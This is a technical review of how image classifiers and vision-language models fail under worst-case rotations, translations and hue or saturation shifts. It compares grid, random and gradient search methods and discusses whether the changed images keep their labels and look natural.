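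The angles that cause errors are also scattered. Engstrom and colleagues tested 50 random ImageNet pictures at many angles and found separate ranges of angles where the model failed, with correct answers in between. A model might be wrong at 8°, right at 12° and wrong again at 26°. Testing only the two ends of the range can therefore miss failures, and a model that is right at 20° may still be wrong at 10°.

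The experiment is weaker evidence against gradient-based search in general. On CIFAR-10, the search did worse than its own random starting point, which could hardly happen if it had kept the worst image it passed through, so the reported figures probably describe the last image of each run. Keeping the worst image and restarting from several random points would have made the search stronger. But with only three parameters there is little reason to do this, because a grid search is practical and needs less access to the model.

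### Cropping and borders

A model might fail on a turned or shifted picture because part of the object has left the frame. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained new models on images with wide black margins.

| Padded images | Clean | Random | Worst-of-10 | Grid, both | Grid, translation only | Grid, rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.81% | 70.23% | 25.51% | 6.55% | 83.38% | 12.44% |
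| ImageNet | 73.60% | 46.59% | 29.51% | 15.38% | 28.03% | 23.81% |

With padding, the ImageNet model's accuracy under the full grid fell from 31.42% to 15.38%. Cropping can't be the cause there, since none of the picture is missing. On CIFAR-10, translation-only accuracy rose from 66.17% to 83.38%, so lost pixels may explain some of the earlier failures under translation, but not those under rotation, where accuracy fell from 24.71% to 12.44%. The padded models had different training images, so the exact differences are hard to interpret.

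Black corners aren't the main cause either. When Engstrom and colleagues replaced the black filling with mirrored borders, the standard CIFAR-10 model's random accuracy rose from 60.76% to 66.42%, but its grid accuracy fell from 8.08% to 5.37%. Black filling gave a grid accuracy of 8.08% in this test but 2.80% in the main results, and they don't explain the difference, so small gaps between grid figures deserve little weight.

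### The smallest transformation that fools a model

Two groups had already looked for the smallest transformation that changes a model's answer, rather than fixing a range and counting failures inside it. With rotation alone, this would give the smallest angle that changes the answer for each image. The share of images whose angle exceeds 10° would be the share on which no rotation of up to 10° changes the answer, and the same measurements could be used for any other range.

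With several parameters, "smallest" needs a definition, because degrees and pixels are different units. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured how much the picture changes along the way. Their score for an image *x* is

$$\Delta(x)=\min_{\varphi}\frac{d(\varphi)}{\|x\|_2}\qquad\text{such that}\qquad f(T(x;\varphi))\neq f(x)$$

where *f* gives the model's answer and *d*(φ) is the length of the shortest path from the original to the transformed image, passing only through other transformed versions. A higher score means that the model tolerates larger transformations.

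Path length is needed because the ℓ2 distance between the start and end images may not increase as the movement gets larger. Suppose a single white pixel on a black background moves to the right. Whether it moves one place or ten, two pixel values change by 1, so the ℓ2 distance is √2. The path length adds up the small changes made along the way, so it is √2 for one place and 10√2, or about 14, for ten.

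Manitest lays a grid over the parameters, with steps of 0.5 pixels for translation, 9° for rotation and 0.1 for scaling. It starts at the original image and repeatedly runs the model on the nearest transformation it has not yet tried. If the prediction changes, the search ends. Otherwise, it updates the distances to the neighbouring grid points and continues. The method uses only the model's predictions, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and its distances are approximate.

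Fawzi and Frossard found that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in tolerance. On MNIST, a convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% had a tolerance score of 1.7 for translations, while a classifier with fixed instead of learned filters had an error of 0.8% and scored 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network cut the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the tolerance score sharply. Even with three layers, for images with an average score or lower, a viewer could hardly see the difference between the original and the version that changed the network's answer.

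Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with gradients so that they could test ImageNet models. Their method, ManiFool, considers one rival category at a time. Let *h* be the score of the current category minus the score of the rival. The search lowers *h* by repeatedly changing the parameters in the direction

$$u=-(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\nabla h$$

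The matrix *J* lists how each pixel changes with each parameter. The gradient ∇*h* describes the ideal pixel change. Rotations and shifts usually can't produce that change exactly, so the formula picks the parameter change that comes closest. ManiFool chooses the length of each step by trying several, and keeps some of the previous step's direction to avoid getting stuck at local maxima. It repeats the search for each of the most likely rival categories and keeps the smallest transformation that changes the model's prediction.

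Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST images. With translation, rotation and scaling together, ManiFool, the gradient search, took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5. ManiFool's average score was 1.26 and Manitest's was 1.25, so ManiFool found transformations almost as small. With translation alone, ManiFool's score was 9% higher than Manitest's. A carefully built gradient search can therefore do well on handwritten digits, although Engstrom and colleagues' simpler gradient search found fewer errors on them than ten random draws did.

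The ImageNet results are harder to judge because Kanbak and colleagues ran only ManiFool there. Engstrom and colleagues objected that, with so many low peaks, nobody knows how close ManiFool came to the smallest transformation. They also found its distance measure harder to interpret than a range in degrees and pixels. Kanbak and colleagues found that deeper models within each family of networks tolerated larger transformations. When they tested random transformations instead, the networks ranked in a similar but not identical order.

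### Newer models

No one appears to have published a full 775-point search on a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have tested newer models on translations alone or on a few fixed changes.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the cropping window across a larger photograph, so that new scenery entered on one side as some left on the other, as happens when a camera turns slightly. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often each model's answer stayed the same. At the nine-pixel setting, which is 4% of the image's width, DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model, kept its answer 95.87% of the time under a random shift but for only 84.16% of images under the worst shift. For OpenCLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, the figures were 90.54% and 65.25%.

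Michaeli and Soudry trained two sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer designed in 2021, and tested all 169 (13 × 13) shifts of up to six pixels. The larger model's accuracy fell from 82.0% on clean images to 70.9% in the worst case, and the smaller model's fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. Pixels shifted out of the frame on one side reappeared on the other, which creates an unnatural seam, so they also tried realistic shifts like those of Shifman and Weiss. The ordinary vision transformer in that comparison lost the most accuracy.

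Researchers have begun to run similar tests on vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) applied eight horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30° in each direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cropped. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test on newer models. Both studies recorded how often an answer changed on average, and how many images had at least one changed answer.

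| Model | Source | Translation: average | Translation: at least once | Rotation: average | Rotation: at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 6.2% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 16.6% |

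These failures also cluster on certain images. Wani and colleagues found that at least one of eight shifts changed the answer on 16.8% of images. Each shift changed 6.2% of answers on average, so the figure would have been about 40% if every image were equally vulnerable. The rotation figures come from only two angles per image, so a search over the whole range would probably find many more changes.

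A changed answer isn't always an error. The model may have been wrong before the rotation, and rotating an image can change the right answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated out the questions that depend on orientation and found that rotation still changed a considerable number of answers to the other questions.

Larger models were not more robust. When Wani and colleagues combined all their changes, including text written over the picture, they found at least one changed answer on 47.1% of images for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 and 67.1% for the 12-billion version. The models in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, for which comparable figures are lacking.

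Average scores can hide this instability. In *GeoBench* (2025), a set of geometry problems with diagrams, random rotations of up to 20° hardly changed the Qwen models' scores. The results of Wani and colleagues suggest how that can happen. Among 6,986 rotated images, 390 correct answers became wrong and 262 wrong answers became correct, so accuracy fell by less than two percentage points although 12.2% of the answers changed. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the encodings of original and rotated images in four image encoders, the parts of such systems that turn a picture into numbers. The encodings grew less alike as the angle increased, most steeply for DINOv2.

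Some newer searches choose later settings using the results of earlier ones, without gradients. *Eva-VLA* (2025) tests models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, with changes that include moving and turning objects in three dimensions. Its search method, CMA-ES, draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, runs the model on each, and then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that did the most harm. Like worst-of-*k*, it needs only the model's outputs, but it concentrates later draws near the most harmful earlier ones. This helps more when failures lie close together in the range than when they are scattered, as Engstrom and colleagues found them to be for angles.

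## Searching for the worst hue, saturation and combination

A tester can search for the worst colour shift, as for the worst rotation, with a grid, random draws or gradient steps. A grid over hue alone takes little compute, but it takes too much once saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast vary as well. The choice of search can also change how robust a model appears. In one study, random draws over hue and saturation reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 5.7%. In another, a gradient search for the worst hue left a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.8% accuracy.

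### Random hue and saturation shifts

Hosseini and Poovendran wanted a colour shift that changes the model's answer while altering the saturation as little as possible. Their algorithm makes up to *N* tries, numbered from *i* = 0 to *N* − 1, and each try draws

$$\delta_H\sim U(0^\circ,\,360^\circ)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta_S\sim U\!\left(-\tfrac{i}{N},\ \tfrac{i}{N}\right)$$

where *U*(*a*, *b*) means a random number between *a* and *b*, with every value equally likely. The program applies the two shifts to every pixel, runs the model, and stops at the first changed answer.

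Hosseini and Poovendran set *N* to 1,000. The first try changes only the hue. By the 101st try the saturation can shift by up to 0.1 in either direction, and by the 501st by up to 0.5. The last tries allow shifts of almost 1, which can turn the whole picture grey or make every colour as vivid as possible. Over a full run, about 330 of the 1,000 tries shift the saturation by 0.1 or less, and about 660 by 0.3 or less. This schedule favours small shifts but doesn't guarantee the smallest, because the search stops at the first shift that works, even if a smaller, untested one would also have worked.

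On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, fell from 93.6% on clean images to 5.7% under the worst colour shifts the search found. A single random hue shift, with saturation unchanged, fooled the network on more than 14% of images.

Colour shifts can also push the model towards a chosen wrong category, and did so in 35.4% of attempts on images it had labelled correctly. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong categories for each image, so colour shifts could produce about three different wrong answers for an average image.

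The result also holds beyond VGG16 and tiny images. *Natural Color Fool* ran the same search on ResNet-18 with 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, and the error rate rose from 16.1% to 93.4%.

### Gradient steps on one parameter at a time

*Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper, presented an early version of a composite attack. Hsiung and colleagues posted the full version in 2022 and published it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2023. The full attack searches over hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast, and can add pixel noise. Brightness adds the same amount to every red, green and blue value, while contrast multiplies them all by the same factor. Both then clip the results to the range from 0 to 1.

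For each operation, the search changes a single number δ by the rule

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[a,b]}\!\left(\delta+s\cdot\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{dL}{d\delta}\right)\right)\qquad\text{with}\qquad s=\frac{2.5\,(b-a)}{2T}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the ends of the allowed range, *T* is the number of steps and *s* is the step size. The rule is PGD applied to a single parameter. Hsiung and colleagues used ten steps in their tests, which gives these step sizes:

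| Operation | Allowed range | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | −180° to 180° | 45° |
| Saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° | 2.5° |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2 added | 0.05 |
| Contrast | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.075 |

The full search works as follows.

1. Choose an order for the operations and a random starting value for each parameter.
2. Apply the first operation to the original image and take up to ten gradient steps on its parameter.
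3. Apply the next operation to the result and adjust its parameter in the same way, leaving the earlier parameters alone. Continue until every operation has had its turn.
4. Choose a new order and start again from the original image, for at most five rounds.

The search stops as soon as the model makes an error.

Adjusting one parameter at a time can miss harmful combinations. A rotation of 4° might cause an error only when the hue also changes, but the search settles the angle before it tries any hue. Hsiung and colleagues therefore also tried adjusting all the parameters together. On a standard CIFAR-10 model, this attack succeeded 30.9% of the time, against 53.6% for the one-at-a-time search. They suggest that the larger number of variables makes the problem harder to optimise. The number of images tried may also matter. If both versions take ten steps, the joint search tests the model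 on ten images per round and the one-at-a-time search on up to 50, any of which may cause an error.

### Learning the order

Five operations have 120 possible orders, and adding pixel noise as a sixth raises the number to 720. Trying them all would be slow, so Hsiung and colleagues use the gradient to choose which order to try next.

The program keeps a square table of weights *Z*, with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each operation. Each row and column adds up to 1. To update the table, the program makes a blended image. At each place in the sequence, it applies every operation separately to the current image and averages the results using that row's weights. The blend depends smoothly on the weights, so the program can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. It adds these gradients to the table, raises *e* to the power of each entry, and then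 repeatedly divides the rows and columns by their sums until they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the attack has only two operations, hue and rotation, and every weight starts at 0.5. If the gradient is 0.4 for "hue first" and "rotation second" and 0 for the other two entries, adding it raises the first two weights to 0.9 and leaves the others at 0.5. Raising *e* to these powers gives 2.46 and 1.65, and dividing each by their total gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the next round applies hue before rotation.

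The attack runs for at most five rounds, so it tries at most five of the 120 possible orders of the operations on each image. The random version shuffles the operations before each round instead.

### Results for standard models

The table gives the accuracy of normally trained models in the tests by Hsiung and colleagues. The network designs date from 2015 and 2016.

| Search | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 |
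|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 76.1% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| Saturation | 72.5% | 94.0% | 92.3% |
| Rotation | 68.2% | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Brightness | 69.2% | 92.1% | 89.1% |
| Contrast | 71.8% | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| All five, random order | 31.2% | 59.7% | 46.0% |
| All five, learned order | 20.6% | 44.2% | 29.9% |

Changing the hue does the most damage of any single operation, but hue also has by far the widest range. The figures therefore don't show that a modest change of hue is worse than a modest rotation.

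Hue also matters less when colour is a weak clue to the category. Hsiung and colleagues ran the same tests on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The hue search lowered a WideResNet-34's accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.3%, while rotation lowered it to 89.7%. House numbers can be any colour, so hue is little help in recognising a digit, whereas it can help identify a frog in CIFAR-10, which is usually green or brown.

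Combining the operations causes errors that none of them causes alone. On ImageNet, the five separate searches lowered accuracy by 25.2, 3.6, 7.9, 6.9 and 4.3 percentage points, or 47.9 in total. Even if each search had caused errors on different images, 28.2% of the images would still have been classified correctly in all five. The combined search with a learned order left 20.6% classified correctly, so at least 7.6% of the images were misclassified only in the combined search. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 24.7% for ResNet-50. Some of these images may have a harmful hue or angle that the separate searches missed, since the combined search tries more versions of each image.

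Rotation lowers accuracy more when added to a colour attack than when used alone. On ImageNet, searching hue and saturation together left 45.8% accuracy. Adding rotation reduced this by 12.4 points to 33.4%, while rotation alone reduced accuracy by only 7.9 points.

Every standard model in the table falls to 0% when the attack also includes pixel noise. The noise alone has the same effect, so these results can't show whether combining it with other changes makes the attack stronger.

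### What the order changes

Some pairs of operations produce different images depending on their order. For a pixel value of 0.5, a brightness shift of +0.2 and a contrast factor of 1.3, shifting first gives (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85. With a shift of −0.2 and a factor of 0.7, multiplying first gives 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.15, while shifting first gives (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.21. Shifting first therefore produces the brightest possible image and multiplying first produces the darkest, so no single order is the worst for every photograph.

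Other pairs give the same image in either order. A hue shift and a saturation factor do so because they act on separate HSV coordinates. Their order can still affect the search, since choosing the hue first may lead to a different pair of values than choosing the saturation first. The gap between random and learned order, which is 10.6 points on ImageNet and 15.5 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, therefore combines two effects, because order changes both which images are possible and which of them the search finds.

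To separate the effect of order from that of the parameter values, a tester would hold the values constant and change only the order. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presents an online demonstration in which users rearrange the operations and see how a model's predictions change. In one sequence, the model first recognises a lifeboat, then labels it a pool table, a tub and finally a pencil box as operations are added. These examples are hand-picked and don't measure how often order alone changes the prediction.

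The order also matters when the attack includes pixel noise. Standard models fail almost every time in either order, but on a norm-robust ImageNet model, Hsiung and colleagues' attack succeeded 72.3% of the time with hue before noise and 64.6% with noise before hue. A likely reason is that noise works best on the exact image it was computed for, so changing the hue afterwards weakens it.

### Why the two hue results differ

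Both teams tested CIFAR-10 models, so the choice of dataset can't explain the gap between 5.7% and 81.8%. A single random hue shift fooled Hosseini and Poovendran's VGG16 on more than 14% of images, while it took a gradient search for the worst hue to fool Hsiung and colleagues' ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the images it had labelled correctly.

The results differ partly because Hosseini and Poovendran changed hue and saturation together, while the 81.8% is for hue alone. Searching both isn't enough to close the gap. When Hsiung and colleagues added saturation to their hue search on ImageNet, accuracy fell only from 50.9% to 45.8%. However, they allowed a much narrower range of saturation. They multiplied it by 0.7 to 1.3, which can move a saturation of 0.5 to anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. Hosseini and Poovendran added or subtracted up to 1, which can move it anywhere between 0 and 1. Addition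 can also tint grey areas, which multiplication leaves grey. A long random search over hue alone would show how much of the drop in accuracy came from saturation, but Hosseini and Poovendran reported only the first try of such a search.

The networks also differ. Hue alone fooled the WideResNet-34 on 19.7% of the CIFAR-10 images it had labelled correctly, against 14.4% for the ResNet-50, so network design matters to some extent, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. In the *Natural Color Fool* experiments, the colour shifts that Hosseini and Poovendran's method found for ResNet-18 also raised a ResNet-50's error rate from 7.5% to 37.0%, so they fooled it on at least 32% of the images it had labelled correctly. Hsiung and colleagues searched for hue shifts directly on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and fooled it on about a third. The photographs and saturation ranges were different, but shifts found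 on another network would normally be much weaker than shifts found on the target itself.

The searches also differ in how many hues they try. Hosseini and Poovendran drew up to 1,000 random hues per image. A ten-step gradient search tries at most 11, counting its starting point, and five runs from different starting points try at most 55. The gradient search's 45° steps are also large enough to jump over a harmful hue. Suppose the loss peaks at a shift of 20° and falls on both sides. A search that starts at 0° moves to 45°, where the loss rises in the opposite direction, and so returns to 0°. It can alternate between these two hues for all ten steps without trying 20°.

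The search can also get stuck at the ends of the hue range. Shifts of −180° and 180° produce the same picture, but the update rule treats them as opposite limits. If the loss is still rising at 180°, the search stays there, even though a worse hue may lie just beyond, at −170°. Letting δ wrap around would allow the search to continue past the limit.

The colours themselves probably wrapped in the experiments, although the formula that Hsiung and colleagues printed clips each pixel's hue at 360°. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) repeated that formula in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*. However, *Composite-Adv*, the code that Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues published for the attack, lists Kornia 0.6.3 among its required software, and Kornia's hue function wraps. The clipped formula is therefore probably a slip in the text. If so, both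 teams shifted hue in the same way, and clipping explains none of the gap.

In an independent re-implementation of the attacks, which also uses Kornia, the hue attack lowered a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's accuracy from 92.72% to 81.65%, almost the same result as the original. This makes a simple programming error less likely, but both implementations use the same kind of gradient search, so they may have missed the same failures. In one example, the model labelled a ship as a frog after a hue shift of only 11°. Whether a search with 45° steps finds such a small shift depends largely on where it starts.

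The most likely explanation is the wider saturation range combined with the much more thorough search. Trying every whole-degree hue shift would test this directly. It would take 360 model runs per image, or 3.6 million for the CIFAR-10 test set, which is less than half as many as Engstrom and colleagues used for their rotation and translation grid. Until someone does this on the same ResNet-50, 81.8% is best read as an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy over hue.

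### Grid search over five parameters

Engstrom and colleagues found that grid search worked much better than gradient search for rotations and translations. But Hsiung and colleagues found that, for their five operations, gradient search fooled the models more often than grid search and took much less time. They applied the operations in one fixed order and gave gradient search five starting points with ten steps per parameter, or 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 steps in all.

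The two findings are compatible because the grids were very different. Engstrom and colleagues could test 31 angles because they had only two other parameters, with five values each. Using 31 values for each of five parameters would require 31⁵, or about 28.6 million, versions of every image. Hsiung and colleagues used at most 12 values per parameter. A grid with 12 values for each parameter still has 12⁵ = 248,832 points, and evenly spaced hues in it are almost 33° apart.

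The grid is at a greater disadvantage when both methods use the same amount of compute. If a gradient step takes about as much compute as two ordinary runs of the model, 250 steps take as much as 500 runs. That is enough for only three values per parameter (3⁵ = 243). For hue, the three values would be −180°, 0° and 180°, and the first and last are the same rotation.

The table shows how quickly the number of versions grows for a grid with moderately fine spacing.

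| Parameters | Values tried for the added parameter | Versions of each image |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 72 (every 5°) | 72 |
| Hue and saturation | 7 | 504 |
| The above and rotation | 11 (every 2°) | 5,544 |
| The above and brightness | 7 | 38,808 |
| The above and contrast | 7 | 271,656 |
| All five, in every order | 120 orders | 32,598,720 |

The gradient search in the composite attack also stopped at the first error, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' version probably ran for a fixed number of steps. When Hsiung and colleagues turned off early stopping, the attack success rate fell by about two percentage points, presumably because some searches moved past an error and ended on an image that the model labelled correctly. This effect could explain only a small part of why gradient search failed on angles, and the uneven loss surface is still the more likely cause.

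Hsiung and colleagues compared gradients only with a grid, the search method that extra parameters weaken most. Worst-of-*k* with 500 random draws would have been a fairer comparison for the same computing time, because extra parameters need not weaken it. Their experiment therefore shows that coarse grids are a poor choice for five parameters, but it doesn't show that gradients are the best choice.

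A grid is the right method for testing hue alone, or hue and saturation together, because it takes little computation, covers the range evenly, and can be repeated exactly. It remains practical for three parameters, such as a rotation with two translations. With four or more, it is better to start with random draws and then take gradient steps from the most harmful ones, stopping at the first error. Without gradients, testers have to rely on random draws alone, or on a method such as CMA-ES if they can see the model's scores as well as its answers. An image should count as correct only if every search fails to find an error, the rule AutoAttack uses for pixel noise.

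### Random draws followed by gradients

*Natural Color Fool* (2022) combines random search with gradient steps. It draws 50 random colourings of a photograph from a library of natural colours and keeps the one that most misleads a network the attacker has full access to. It then takes 15 gradient steps on the nine numbers that control how the three channels mix in CIELAB, a colour space designed to match human perception more closely than RGB. It repeats this process ten times from new draws and keeps the best result.

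This extra freedom did not increase errors on ResNet-18, the network that guided the search. The method caused errors on 92.9% of images, while Hosseini and Poovendran's two-parameter search caused errors on 93.4%. The extra freedom did increase errors when the researchers showed the same images to other networks.

| Model shown the images | Clean images | Hosseini and Poovendran's search | *Natural Color Fool* |
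|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used for the search) | 16.1% errors | 93.4% errors | 92.9% errors |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% errors | 37.0% errors | 66.7% errors |
| VGG-19 | 11.4% errors | 46.9% errors | 72.1% errors |
| ViT-S, a vision transformer | 13.3% errors | 44.5% errors | 53.0% errors |

The more elaborate method makes sense for an attacker who can't query the target, but a tester who can run the model directly has much less reason to use it, since 1,000 random draws of two parameters were enough to fool ResNet-18 on nearly every image.

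Computing time becomes a bigger obstacle when researchers compare many models. Sun and colleagues tested a large number of candidate networks against norm-bounded, single-operation and composite attacks to find more robust designs. To save time, they measured which tests gave similar results across networks and merged those, so each candidate needed fewer searches.

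## Whether the changed image keeps its label and looks natural

A search for the worst rotation or hue shift counts every changed answer as an error. This is fair only if the right answer stays the same across the whole range. Hosseini and Poovendran described their recoloured images as natural-looking and said the original object was recognisable in all of them. They thought rotated images might look unnatural because of the black borders and tilted objects. They supported this with sample pictures rather than a survey.

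### Three meanings of "natural"

Calling a changed image natural may mean that people would still give it the same label, that they would not notice the change, or that a camera pointed at the same scene could have recorded it. An image can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two.

| Image | Same label | Change goes unnoticed | A camera could have recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow in a field, with all hues shifted by half a turn so that the grass is magenta | yes | no | no |
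| A lemon on a white plate, with the hue shifted to the green of a lime | no | yes | no |
| A ripe tomato under a green lamp, where the possible labels are "ripe" and "unripe" | no | no | yes |

The hue shift turns the lemon green but leaves the plate white, whereas green light would colour both. No camera could have recorded that scene, but a viewer who never saw the original would not suspect that the image had been altered.

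Whether people notice a change also depends on what they can compare it with. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish indistinguishable changes, which nobody can detect even next to the original, from non-suspicious images, which only have to look real on their own. Small norm budgets are meant to keep changes indistinguishable. A large hue shift is visible next to the original, so the changed image can at best be non-suspicious.

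Which condition matters depends on the purpose of the test. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will tolerate odd cropping if they can follow the fight, so the pirate only has to preserve the content. A test of everyday failures, however, needs images that a camera could record. A photograph rotated by 10° with black corners has obviously been edited, but a tilted camera gives the same view of the object, so the rotation is still a reasonable test.

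All of these tests need the label to survive, because otherwise the model may be right to change its answer.

### The shape-bias argument

Hosseini and Poovendran base their case for colour shifts on "shape bias", the tendency to name things by their shape.

1. People name objects by shape more than by colour.
2. A shift in hue and saturation leaves the shape visible.
3. People would therefore give the recoloured image the same label.
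4. A classifier should give the label that people would give.
5. A classifier that changes its answer has therefore made an error.

For the first premise, they cite a 1988 experiment by the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones. According to Scientific American, the researchers showed children a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy, called it a "dax", and asked which of seven other toys were daxes too. The other toys differed in size, material or shape. A summary in the grants database Grantome mentions texture and size but also omits colour, so the experiment seems to be weak evidence about colour. *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* cites better evidence from later studies, in which children also preferred shape to colour. But this kind of experiment uses unfamiliar objects, which have no usual colour to depart from.

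Many familiar objects have a typical colour. Keha, Henik and Kalanthroff (2026), in *Is "sky" bluer than "grass" is green?*, asked 298 people in the UK to match 143 words with colours. Lemon, lime, tomato and stop sign were among the words strongly linked to a single colour. People recognise such objects more slowly in the wrong colour, as *Coding of Visual Object Features and Feature Conjunctions in the Human Brain* notes with the example of a purple banana. They still see a banana, so the image keeps its label.

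Food may be a partial exception to shape bias. *Core knowledge and its limits* reports that adult rhesus macaques generalise what they learn about a new food to others of the same colour, even when the shape changes. Human adults and children also categorise food differently from other objects, but infants don't.

The second premise is roughly true for moderate colour shifts, but it fails when a shift removes the contrast between an object and its background. This can happen because HSV value is not the same as perceived brightness.

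The third premise is the weakest, because it doesn't follow from a general preference for shape. If two categories have nearly the same shape, people have to use something else to tell them apart.

- **Ripe and unripe fruit.** The average colour that Keha and colleagues' participants chose for a banana has a hue of 57°, and the average for grass has a hue of 112°. A shift of 55° turns the first hue into the second, and about half of that gives the yellow-green of an unripe banana.
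- **Lemons and limes.** A similar shift turns a lemon into a passable lime. ImageNet has a category for lemons but none for limes, so a test on ImageNet would mark every answer except "lemon" as wrong, although "lemon" is no longer what people would say.
- **Traffic lights.** A shift of 120° turns a red lamp green. The picture still shows a traffic light, which is all that ImageNet asks. For a driving system that has to choose between "stop" and "go", the shift reverses the right answer.
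- **The digits 6 and 9.** Half a turn makes one into the other. The usual test range of 30° either way stays well short of this, but a test that allowed every angle would demand the impossible.

The traffic light example shows that whether a changed image keeps its label depends as much on the list of possible labels as on the image.

Hosseini and Poovendran also cited evidence that networks trained on ImageNet have their own shape bias, but researchers still disagree about this. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much accuracy people and networks lost. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. A reply, *Revisiting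 Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), objects that the two operations removed different amounts of useful information. With the amounts matched, five convolutional networks relied more on texture than on shape.

The argument for colour shifts can hold under either result, because the test should catch networks that rely on colour where people don't. But Burgert and colleagues also found that medical imaging models relied mainly on colour, which is a bigger problem for the argument because colour may well be the evidence for the right answer in some medical images. A hue shift could then destroy information that a doctor would need too.

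### SCOOTER: do people notice?

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025; since revised) is the largest test of whether people notice such changes. It used ratings from 346 participants and covered six attacks. Three recolour photographs, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 changed ones, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

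Fazlija and colleagues had 74 people rate real images and images changed by Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation attack. The changed images averaged −1.06 and the real ones +0.92. That gap is almost ten times the 0.2 limit the researchers had set for treating the two groups as equivalent. None of the other attacks met that limit either. The least noticeable one used a diffusion model and scored −0.52, against +0.59 for real images.

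These ratings refute the claim that people don't notice the changes, but they don't measure whether the images kept their labels, because nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed. Participants also had instructions to count unusual colouring, including greyscale, as modification. A participant who chose "definitely modified" for a blue strawberry was following those instructions, and might still have called it a strawberry without hesitation.

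The attack fooled its target, a norm-robust ResNet-50, in only 14.2% of attempts in this study. That figure probably understates the model's general vulnerability to colour shifts, because Fazlija and colleagues picked photographs that the model had classified correctly with the highest confidence, usually three per category. They also removed pictures containing more than one ImageNet object.

The choice of target may also have affected the ratings. Participants rated only changed images that had fooled the model, and the search allows larger saturation shifts the longer it runs. An attack on a hard target therefore tends to need more visible changes to succeed than an attack on an easy one.

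Automatic measures of image quality cannot replace human ratings here. *Natural Color Fool* fooled the model in 92.2% of attempts and had the best combined score on eight such measures, but people gave its images the lowest average rating of all six attacks, −1.69. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, worked better as a first check and rated 89% of the hue-and-saturation images negatively. But it detected only 29% of the images from the attack that people found hardest to spot.

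*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that gradually adds changes such as snow or a cartoon style, used a survey to check separately whether images kept their label and whether the change was visible. Reviewers judged that only 3 of 300 sampled images no longer showed the right category. The share of images with a clearly visible change rose from 24% at the mildest setting to 84% at the strongest. No comparable survey of labels seems to exist for worst-case hue shifts.

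### When a model ignores a change that matters

A model can also make the opposite error and keep its answer when the right answer has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call an image *x*\* that causes this an invariance adversarial example. It meets three conditions:

$$f(x^*)=f(x)\qquad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

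Here *f* gives the model's label for an image, and 𝒪 gives the label people would choose. The model must classify the original image *x* correctly, and people must still see some valid category in *x*\*.

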